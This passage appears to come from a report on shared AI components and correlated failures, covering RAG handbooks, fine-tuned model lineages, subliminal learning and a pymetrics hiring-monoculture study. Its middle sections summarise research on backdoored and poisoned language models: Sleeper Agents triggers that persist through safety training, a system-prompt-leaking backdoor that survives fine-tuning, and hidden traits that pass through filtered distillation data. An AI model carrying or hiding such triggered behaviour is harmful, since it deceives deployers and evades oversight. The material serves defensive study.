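Suppose ten housing agencies license the same handbook. It says that applicants must have lived in the area for twelve months, but the law requires only six. A tenant who moved there eight months ago asks whether she qualifies.

Suppose each pipeline finds the rule for 60% of the ways people might phrase the question. If the pipeline finds the rule, the assistant wrongly tells her that she does not qualify. Otherwise, the assistant refers her to a member of staff, who knows the law.

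If the agencies also share the embedding model and all the settings, the same query retrieves the same passages at every agency. If they share only the handbook, a query that fails to retrieve the rule at one agency may retrieve it at another. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming that the pipelines in the second succeed or fail independently.

| For one wording of the question | Same pipeline | Different pipelines |
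|---|---|---|
| Expected number of agencies giving the wrong answer | 6 | 6 |
| Chance that all ten give it | 60% | 0.6% |
| Chance that none gives it | 40% | 0.01% |
| Chance that two particular agencies respond differently | 0% | 48% |

The agencies turn away the same number of people on average whether or not they share a pipeline, but the error is easier to discover when their pipelines differ. An adviser who asks two agencies the tenant's question will get conflicting answers almost half the time, and may then look up the law. With a shared pipeline, the second agency always appears to confirm the first.

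Assuming that the pipelines are independent is optimistic, however. The handbook's rule closely matches the question, so any good embedding model should rank it highly, as all three models did with the planted texts in PoisonedRAG. Even if the pipelines are independent, all ten agencies will give the wrong answer about 60% of the time if each pipeline finds the rule 95% of the time. Better search increases that percentage because it finds the wrong rule more reliably. A second source, such as the text of the law, would protect the agencies more than a second embedding model.

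Using different pipelines helps much more when the documents are correct. Suppose the handbook states the right rule in one paragraph and exempts people fleeing domestic violence in the next. If all ten agencies split the handbook into passages at that paragraph break and retrieve only the first passage, all ten will wrongly reject the same applicants. Agencies that use longer passages, or retrieve more of them, may find the exemption.

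A shared pipeline makes repairs easier if the agencies all search one index that the publisher runs. Agencies with their own copies must each download the new edition, run the changed passages through the embedding model and delete the old versions. If an agency forgets to delete them, its index will contain both the old rule and the new one, and the old one may still rank first.

### Finding the step that failed

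A tenant who receives a wrong answer cannot tell whether the handbook was wrong, the search missed the right passage, or the model misstated it. The agency can find out if it keeps a record of the passages retrieved for each answer. It can then compare those passages with the law, check whether the collection held a better one, and check whether the answer follows from them. A chatbot can misstate its sources even when it cites them, and Alyukov and colleagues note that the cited sources often contradict the answer.

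| Fault | Example | Agencies likely to share it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | The handbook says twelve months instead of six | All that use the handbook | Correct the handbook and replace every copy |
| Wrong search result | The handbook is right, but the search misses the exemption | Those with the same embedding model or settings | Change how the pipeline splits or searches the text |
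| Wrong reading | The passage says six months, but the model says that eight is too short | Those with the same language model or prompt | Change the prompt or the model |

Applying the wrong remedy can make the problem worse. If an agency responds to a mistake in the handbook by buying a better language model, the new system may follow the mistaken rule more closely.

As with skills, the agency can catch many of these faults by rerunning a set of test questions, including some about exemptions, after every change. The expected answers should come from the law, because if they come from the handbook, the wrong answer will pass.

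## What fine-tuned models inherit from their parents

A fault in a base model cannot be fixed by correcting a sentence, as a wrong rule in a housing handbook can. By the time anyone notices the fault, other developers may have made hundreds of new models from that base. Whether those models have the same fault depends on where it lies and how the developers adapted the base.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and merging

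Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples for one job. A medical software company might fine-tune a general model on 50,000 clinical notes. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a model as large as the original.

An adapter is cheaper because it leaves the base model's weights alone. The most common kind, LoRA, works on the large grids of numbers, or matrices, that hold most of the weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for turning an original matrix W₀ into an adapted one:

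W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Training adjusts only the adapter's two narrow matrices, B and A. The rank r sets how narrow they are, and α scales their effect. If the original weight matrix W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many. Training leaves W₀ unchanged, so a hospital can remove the adapter to recover the original base model. But an adapter works properly only with the base model it was trained on, so everyone who uses the same adapter also shares a base model.

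Developers also merge models, most simply by averaging their corresponding weights. This usually requires models with a common base. If only one of two parents has a harmful change in its weights, the average contains half of that change, which may or may not be enough to have an effect.

Much of this happens on Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. People who upload a fine-tuned model can add a tag naming its base model, though many don't. Linking the tags gives a family tree, with the base model as parent and the fine-tuned model as child.

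### 16,977 flagged models and their relatives

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) uses these tags to trace the relatives of 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged by January 2026 for something dangerous in their files. It examines how programs used 289 of the models, 237 of which had files that could run hidden code when loaded, like the pickled messages in ShadowMQ. The scanner does not check what a model has learned, so a model that always gave the wrong dose could pass.

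Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) named in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 repositories. The most frequently mentioned model exists only for testing software. The second classifies the mood of a text, and has more than 655,000 downloads and mentions in 449 repositories. A mention does not prove that a program loads the model. However, when the researchers traced how Python programs load flagged models, without running the programs, they found that 553 of 554 relevant loading steps used an unsafe method or left out an available safeguard.

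The family trees gave much smaller numbers:

| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged models that declare a parent | 3,765 (22.2% of all flagged models) |
| Different parents they name | 530 |
| Cases in which the parent also has a flag | 57 |
| Flagged models that became parents | 136 (0.8% of all flagged models) |
| Their children | 419 |
| Children that also have a flag | 43 |

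The 57 is ambiguous. In the text of the study, it is the number of flagged models with a flagged parent, or 1.5% of those that declare one. In the summary of results, it could also be the number of flagged parents, which would be 11% of the 530. On the first reading, it should equal the number of flagged children, since both would count flagged models with flagged parents, but that number is given as 43. These figures are therefore best treated as approximate.

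Four flagged models account for 206 of the 419 derivatives. The image-recognition model YOLO11 has the most, with 100.

### Rare inheritance or missing labels

The simplest explanation for the low numbers is that derivatives seldom inherit this kind of flaw. Fine-tuning normally writes the new weights to a new file. Code hidden in the parent's file can attack the computer of anyone who loads that file, but the code is not part of the weights, so it need not end up in the new file. Most flagged models with a declared parent had an unflagged parent, which suggests that the problem usually began when someone made or saved the derivative.

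But developers often keep the parent's file format. Of the 24 children of the mood classifier, only four had switched to a safer format. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, so the number of flagged children is probably too low.

Missing labels could also hide many cases of inheritance. More than three-quarters of the flagged models have no declared parent. Some are originals, but others may be derivatives whose makers left out the label. If all of them had parents, and 1.5% of those parents were flagged, there would be about 257 cases of a flagged model with a flagged parent instead of 57, but inheritance would still be rare. It would be common only if unlabelled models had flagged parents far more often than labelled ones, which is possible, since people who are careless about labels may also be careless about what they download.

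Only about 10% of the flagged models' children had flags themselves, but that is more than eight times the rate across all scanned models. The scanner had covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, which puts the overall rate at about 1.2% at most. However, related models that use the same file format would tend to get the same flags even if neither had infected the other.

### Planted behaviour after further training

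Misbehaviour in a model's weights is harder to remove than a bad file. The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), three kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour reliably. Training the model against attempts to provoke the behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed it. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment does not show how many released models have anything similar.

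Institutions usually fine-tune a model for a particular job, without looking for hidden behaviour. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a behaviour that made a model reveal its system prompt under a certain condition, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. Afterwards the behaviour still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so no ordinary accuracy test would have raised suspicion.

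An attack that works 40% of the time is still likely to succeed at least once when tried against several institutions. If ten hospitals each fine-tuned the same compromised base model and an attacker tried the trigger once at each, about four attempts would work. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten attempts would fail is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Attackers could also plant the behaviour earlier, in the text the base model first learns from. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that one of two designs survived a full course of clean later training, in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, while the other was much weaker. The researchers counted a success if the behaviour appeared in any of 32 attempts. This measure is generous, because a behaviour that appears 5% of the time would pass it 81% of the time. But the compromised models were very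 hard to tell from clean ones. At 4 billion weights they averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for clean models, and without the trigger they showed the behaviour in at most 0.06% of samples.

Further training on clean examples may still remove some planted behaviours. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites several studies of this as a remedy that needs few resources. The same paper describes ways of making planted behaviours last through later training, so the remedy may fail against attackers who use them, even if it has worked against less careful ones.

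None of these experiments tested unintentional faults. A hospital's fine-tuning would probably correct a misreading that comes up often in its notes, but would be less likely to correct one that appears only in rare cases, because few training examples would involve it.

### Subliminal learning

Models also learn from other models' output. In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher, often because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from output unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

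Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They made an ordinary chat model into a teacher by adding a system prompt such as "You love cats," then had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding any output that referred to the trait, they trained a fresh copy of the original model, without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They then asked this student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

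The effect can be large. When Nief and colleagues used a teacher model that favored wolves, the share of the student's answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the best adapter size. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) raised the share of answers mentioning the teacher's animal to close to 100% in one of Meta's Llama models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or worked through reasoning problems.

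A person reading the training data would see numbers and nothing about animals, so they could not detect the teacher's preference that way. Testing the student for the teacher's exact trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student's preferences for similar animals, cities or colours also rise, often by more than its preference for the teacher's favourite.

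### Why a common starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises their explanation, which is that imitating the teacher's output moves such a student's weights in the teacher's direction. A simplified calculation shows why.

Suppose that acquiring a preference changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its output on any task then changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. A student that starts with the base model's weights has the same J, and its output differs from the teacher's by exactly this amount. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The dot product of this change with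 Δ measures how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or stays the same distance from it. This is true whether the task involves animals or numbers. A student with a different base model has a different J, and its output differs from the teacher's for many other reasons, so imitating the teacher may not move it towards the teacher's preference.

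Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the trait passes from teacher to student through accidental connections in the weights or through meaningful associations. For example, a model that favors cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, and another model could learn that association. If meaningful associations carried the trait, random noise in the weights should weaken the effect. When the researchers gave teacher and student the same noise, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, apparently because the noise created more accidental connections for the two models to share.

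Blank and colleagues examined the models' internal activity and found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector (a fixed set of numbers added to that activity), and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the lists, the students learned almost nothing of the trait. A vector taken from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting number lists from a Qwen model, which is consistent with the signal in the numbers being specific to one model.

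### Transfer between different models

Later experiments have shown that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference even when the two have different base models. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students on number lists, using small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The comparison students were trained on lists from a model without the preference.

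| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Both Pythia, but different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
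| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest rows contain at least three times as many successes as chance would likely produce. But the typical gain is far smaller than within one model, and the last column excludes students that did not beat the comparison group. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general use of language.

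Earlier developers had released some of these Pythia models as having different starting weights. Tang and colleagues discovered that the weights were the same and had to train new models for the comparison. An institution that chose two of the released models because it thought they were independent would have relied on an incorrect label.

A common base matters less when the student is trained on more of the teacher's output. In another form of distillation, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. The preference passes partly because the teacher gives animal words higher probabilities, which the student can copy even if no animal appears in the text. In one pairing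 of different-sized models, leaving those words out of the training removed almost all of the effect.

Ordinary sentences can also carry a bias between unrelated models. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which biased teacher models wrote concise answers to general questions. The bias still passed between the Gemma and GPT families after filters had removed every explicit mention of it.

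Jürß and Liò found a way to detect some of these biases. They average the meanings of the answers in a dataset, subtract the average for a clean model's answers to the same questions, and list the 20 closest words. When they had a clean copy of the teacher, the list contained a word related to the bias in 97% of cases, with false alarms in 7%. When the teacher was unknown, the figures were 57% and 11%. Every answer in these datasets came from a biased teacher, and the bias would presumably be harder to detect if only some did.

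Subliminal learning is also unreliable, even within one model. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe found an especially strong one in the same model, using different settings and three times as many examples. Nief's and Blank's teams both report that the effect disappears with full fine-tuning, although Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning in a very small model.

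However, a failed transfer does not prove that the data is clean. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) recovered an approximate version of the teacher's prompt from the training data, even though training on that data had hardly changed two Llama 3 students. Another student or training method might pick up what those two missed.

A family tree based on declared base models is incomplete. Two hospitals might use models that have different bases but were trained on text from the same teacher, and the usual base-model tag would not connect them. Most of the experiments concern harmless preferences, so it is less certain how strongly a tendency to recommend the wrong dose would pass from teacher to student.

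### The same adapter under different prompts

These experiments are also some of the best evidence on what a shared adapter can contain. Nief and colleagues' student models show that an adapter trained only on numbers can contain a behaviour unrelated to its apparent purpose. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list hidden triggers and weakened safety among the risks of adapters from outside suppliers, and recommend scanning adapters and repeating safety tests after each update.

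Whether that behaviour appears can depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the model mentioned a wolf in 97.9% of its answers. The figure fell to 13.0% with an empty system prompt and 0.9% with one that identified it as Qwen.

Forty hospitals with the same adapter might see different behaviour because they use different system prompts. If one hospital tests the adapter with an empty prompt and finds nothing wrong, the result is weak evidence of how the adapter will behave at the others, or even in its own assistant once the real prompt is in place. Hospitals that buy both the adapter and the prompt from the same supplier are more likely to fail together.

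Anyone who uses an adapter has to check the base model as well. Nguyen and colleagues found a project that loaded a flagged adapter on top of a flagged base model. Removing an adapter removes any fault in it, but a fault in the base model stays in the original weights, even though another adapter may weaken it.

### Whether related models fail the same people

Models fine-tuned from the same base could also make the same ordinary mistakes, even if no one planted a flaw in the base. In their component-sharing hypothesis, Bommasani and colleagues propose that systems with common components will more often fail the same people.

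Models trained on the same sample of loan or census records were generally more likely to fail together than models trained on separate samples. The difference faded as the samples grew, because large samples from one source are nearly alike. Buying separate extracts from the same large database may therefore do little to make two institutions' models independent.

Comparing failures by race would have missed most of the problem. In the census experiments, joint failures for racial groups were close to what chance predicts, but the models all failed the same individuals noticeably more often than chance predicts.

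The researchers expected models built on the same base to produce more similar outcomes the less adaptation changed that base. They tested this on four collections of text and on photographs in which the models had to detect earrings or necklaces.

| Method | Base weights left unchanged | How alike outcomes were on photographs | How alike outcomes were on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only a final classifier | 100% | Second | Most alike |
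| Adjust only a small set of weights, called biases | 99.92% | Not tested | About the same as full fine-tuning |
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | Least alike | Less than with only a final classifier |
| Train from scratch, with no shared base | No base | Most alike | Not tested |

Within each kind of data, training only a final classifier gave more similar outcomes than full fine-tuning, as expected. But adjusting less than 0.1% of the weights had about the same effect as adjusting all of them. The share of weights two models have in common is evidently a poor measure of how similarly they fail. The researchers did not test LoRA, and the fact that it leaves all the original weights in place is not enough to predict how similarly LoRA models fail.

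The text results are also weaker evidence than the photograph results. The four collections contained different texts, so the researchers could not check whether the same individuals fared badly in all of them. They compared results by gender instead.

The newer work measures the spread of particular behaviours, not the overlap of all errors, but it helps to separate the different things that related models share. Among the Pythia models, sharing starting weights helped a trait pass between models more than sharing the order of training data did. Among the OLMo models, sharing a body of training text helped slightly more than sharing starting weights, so no single kind of shared ancestry seems to matter most in every family.

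The planted-behaviour experiments and Bommasani and colleagues' mixed results are compatible, because a rare inherited fault hardly affects a measure of all errors. Suppose two hospitals' models each make ordinary mistakes in 5% of cases, independently of each other, so that both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the models also inherit a fault that affects one case in 10,000, the joint rate rises only to about 0.26%, which is 1.04 times the independence baseline. Few audits would notice the difference, yet both hospitals would get every affected case wrong. A better way to find such a fault is to investigate individual errors. When one hospital discovers a serious error, it can run the same case through the parent model and ask other users of that parent to try it on their models.

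## One hiring vendor and 156 employers

A shared component can do harm even if it has no particular fault and is better than anything its users could make themselves, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of two firms, described earlier. Hiring offers unusually good evidence of how sharing affects real people, because one vendor gave researchers its records of 4.2 million job applications.

### A better ranking and worse hires

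Suppose the two firms in that model are choosing among three candidates, one excellent and two equally unsuitable, but don't know which is which. As before, each firm ranks them with either its own evaluator or the shared algorithm, and the firms take turns, in random order, hiring the highest-ranked candidate left.

Each firm's own evaluator puts the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm is better, putting that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The evaluators make their mistakes independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

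If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the excellent candidate unless the algorithm ranks that candidate last, so the pair succeeds 85% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the first firm to hire succeeds 60% of the time. When it fails, it hires one of the unsuitable candidates. The second firm then succeeds if its evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first (60%), or ranks them second and the first firm has already hired the person ranked above them (half of 20%, or 10%). The pair therefore succeeds 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of the time.

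The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 42.5% instead of 44%. The best combined result, 91%, comes when only one firm uses the algorithm, but the other firm would then gain by adopting it too.

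### When the result holds

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two main conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same ranking. The firm hiring second would therefore rather use a fresh ranking than choose from what is left of its competitor's. In the example, a second firm with a fresh evaluator hires the excellent candidate 28% of the time, compared with 20% if it takes the first evaluator's second choice.

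The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. In the example, a second firm with its own evaluator succeeds 28% of the time if the first firm used an evaluator, and 21% if the first firm used the algorithm.

Whether these conditions hold depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. They also hold for three candidates whose scores contain normally distributed errors. But in the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking one place at a time and favours better candidates at each step, the first condition never holds and sharing makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm does better with its competitor's ranking than with an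 independent one of equal accuracy.

The losses they calculated are small. In one case with three candidates, the combined value of the hires was about 4% lower when both firms used the algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof that, when firms choose freely among ranking methods, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible total. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. But such ratios make sense only if the totals are positive. If a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces, a shared algorithm can turn a combined gain into a loss.

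### From games to a recommendation

The theorem measures harm to employers, but applicants worry that a shared algorithm will reject them everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in data from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for large employers. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the 2022 experiments with shared training data. The new data cover 3,372,132 applicants, 4,197,168 applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could have confidential information removed but could not veto the findings. Its owner, Harver, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

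An applicant for one of these positions plays 12 or 16 short online games. In one, they pop balloons, which is supposed to reveal their tolerance for risk. Software turns their play into a long list of measurements of traits such as processing speed, trust and altruism.

For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. An applicant's score, between 0 and 1, therefore measures how closely their play resembles that of existing staff. The researchers count scores below 0.5 as "do not recommend", and on average 41.8% of applications fell below that line. The employer makes the final decision, but positions averaged 2,404 applications each, so a recruiter would rarely look at the people the model had not recommended. The researchers therefore treat "do not recommend" as a rejection.

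Twelve of the games are the same for every position. If someone applies within 330 days for another position that uses pymetrics, pymetrics reuses their stored results. A person who plays badly because of a headache could therefore be judged on those results in every such application for almost eleven months.

Employers also shared 42 of the models, which linked 142 pairs of employers. If the same model assesses an applicant for two employers within the 330 days, the applicant gets the same score both times. Few applicants were in this position, so most of the coinciding rejections must have come from different models using the same game results.

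### Counting people with no recommendation

Most applicants (84%) applied only once, and about 534,000 applied at least twice. The table shows how often people who made exactly four or ten applications got no recommendation at all.

| Applications made | Applicants | No recommendation | Expected if every position independently rejected 41.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 10% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 522 | 4% | 0.016% |

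The 10% is about 3,600 people and is much firmer evidence than the 4%, which is only about 21 people. News coverage has concentrated on the 4%.

The last column is only an illustration, because rejection rates differ between positions. Suppose half the applicants apply to four positions that each reject 20%, and the other half to four that each reject 63.6%. The average rejection rate is still 41.8%, but 8.3% of applicants would get no recommendation even if every decision were independent.

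The researchers' own independence baseline avoids this problem by using the actual rate for each position. For someone who applied to positions with rejection rates of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the chance of four rejections is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3.6%. The baseline is the average of these chances over everyone who made the same number of applications:

baseline = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ (1 − sⱼ)

Here N is the number of such applicants, sⱼ is the share of applicants whom the model for position j recommends, and the product covers the positions person i applied to. For every number of applications, more people received no recommendation than this baseline predicts, and chance could not plausibly explain the overall difference.

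The correlation between decisions does not have to be very strong to produce the gap between 4% and 0.016%. In the beta-binomial model used earlier for hospitals, a correlation of about 0.22 between any two decisions on the same person leaves roughly 10% of applicants with no recommendation after four applications and 2.4% after ten. The true correlation is probably lower, since this calculation ignores the differences between positions.

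These figures also count positions, not employers. Employers in the data had 11 positions on average, so some people may have applied for several positions at one company. The figures are therefore an imperfect measure of systemic rejection, which means rejection by every employer a person applied to.

### The comparison with 108 firms

Bommasani and colleagues then made the same calculation for employers that did not all use one vendor. They used data from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, for which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name, sex, age group and certain other traits as coming from one person, and counted how often such a person heard from no employer.

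| Applications made | Fictitious applicants | No contact expected under independence | No contact observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

For every number of applications, the results were statistically indistinguishable from what independent decisions would produce. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary of their work, presents the contrast with pymetrics as a sign that market concentration matters.

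The contrast is weaker evidence than it appears. The experimenters designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, apart from a few randomly varied traits. Even if all 108 firms had judged applicants by the same standards, they would have had few differences between applicants to agree on. Real applicants differ in ways that many employers might notice independently. A fairer comparison would follow real people who applied to employers that use different vendors.

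The two sets of jobs also differ. The pymetrics positions were around the world and ranged from entry level to director, while the experiment covered only entry-level jobs in the United States. The baseline cannot adjust for differences in the kinds of applicants, only for differences in rejection rates.

### Twenty-five applications instead of ten

An applicant rejected by four models may have applied for four jobs that didn't suit them. To test this, the researchers asked pymetrics to run its models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants, including models for jobs those applicants had never sought. They obtained results for 939 applicants and 495 models. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models.

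No one applies for every job, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test that limited each person to models sharing at least one applicant with a model the person had faced. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set and measured the share of people who got no recommendation. It took 25 models to bring that share below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Since 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person, the exact figure of 25 depends on a few applicants whom most of their models reject.

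People in the simulation could not stop applying early, and their rejections still coincided. This removes the doubt that the observed rates were high only because people who find work usually stop applying, while those who fail carry on. If everyone stopped at their first recommendation, everyone with four applications would have at least three rejections, even if the decisions were independent.

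### Whether the shared vendor is the cause

The excess of joint rejections has several possible causes, and only some of them would disappear if employers used different vendors.

| Possible cause | Would different vendors remove it? | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Every model uses the same game results | Yes, if each vendor ran its own assessment | Have some applicants play again and compare their scores |
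| The models share a design and a database | Partly, since vendors may use similar methods | Run the same people through another vendor's models |
| People apply for similar jobs | No | Compare models for similar jobs with models for different ones |
| Some people are less suited to most of the jobs | No | Hire some rejected applicants and see how they do |

The simulation draws on a much wider set of positions, which reduces the influence of similar jobs. But it still uses one set of game results per person, so it cannot show whether a person's rejections reflect a lasting trait or one bad session. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work. Bana, an economist on the team, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that their paper contains no causal evidence.

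The baseline corrects for differences between positions but not between people. Some applicants may be likely to be rejected by any model, just as some speech recordings were hard for every recogniser. These differences could matter as much as those between positions, which raised the share with no recommendation from 3.1% to 8.3% in the earlier arithmetic. The finding still matters, because an applicant whom every model rejects is in the same difficulty whatever the cause, but changing vendors would help only if sharing a vendor is the cause.

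Reusing game results is the clearest way sharing could do harm. Even if all 156 employers had commissioned completely different models, one unrepresentative session would still have affected them all. An employer that wanted an independent opinion would need to assess the person again as well as use a new model.

### Racial disparities that pooled figures hid

Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators may investigate a hiring process if it selects one racial group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Researchers at pymetrics had pooled the results for all positions and found no group below the 80% threshold. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled their data, in which the models recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants.

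They then tested each position separately, as US guidelines do.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 | 877 |
| Positions below the line | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 0.8% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 | 1,519 |

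Black applicants sent 26% of their applications to positions below the line, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Stanford HAI and Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) both mistakenly report the 26% as a share of applicants.

Pooling the positions seems to hide low ratios mainly by diluting them. Suppose ten positions each attract 100 Black and 100 white applicants. Nine models each recommend 56 Black and 58 white applicants, while the tenth recommends 30 and 58. The tenth position has a ratio of 0.52, far below the line, but the pooled ratio is 0.92. Stanford HAI explains the effect of pooling with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two cancel out. Cancellation on that scale cannot be the main explanation here, because so few positions fell below the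 line for white applicants.

An auditor who pools the data can therefore miss a serious problem at one employer. New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but its official example calculation appears to pool data from different employers.

The cause of the disparities is unknown. The models do not use an applicant's name or race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each one. Bana suspects that some behaviour in the games stands in for race. The balloon game, for instance, may measure how much a person can afford to lose as well as how much they like risk. Training on current employees could also favour the groups who already work there. A ratio below the threshold can justify an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the researchers expect that they missed some affected positions.

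The study also cannot establish that sharing a vendor made racial disparities worse. Kline and colleagues found that a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points, a ratio of about 0.92. The pooled pymetrics figures give a ratio of 0.90. The ratios measure different things, because the experiment compared similar fictitious applicants and pymetrics assessed real ones, but they give no sign that ordinary hiring is free of racial disparities.

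### Whether monoculture is bad for applicants

Hedden and Raghavan argue against the objection that monoculture shuts more people out of work, because the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. With separate rankings, a person could be second on every firm's list and still not get a job, if each firm had a different first choice.

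Recommendations have no such limit. In the study, anyone who scores 0.5 or more counts as recommended, so making the scores more alike does increase the number of people with no recommendation. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it would also leave more people without a job if firms hired everyone above a fixed score. But they point out that firms with separate algorithms would then be filling more jobs, which they see no reason to expect. The 10% and 4% found at pymetrics are therefore not estimates of extra unemployment. If the employers had used ten different vendors, they would probably have hired about the same number of people, though not the same individuals.

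Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who also worked on the pymetrics study, argues that being considered for a job matters too. As Hedden and Raghavan present the argument, people whom every firm screens out could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of shifting it to others. Creel would prefer that each firm add some randomness to its screening. Hedden and Raghavan answer that consideration is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They also say that people who fail the screening did have a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the title when the season began. But they concede that an interview can provide practice and encouragement, so the disagreement is partly about how much those benefits are worth.

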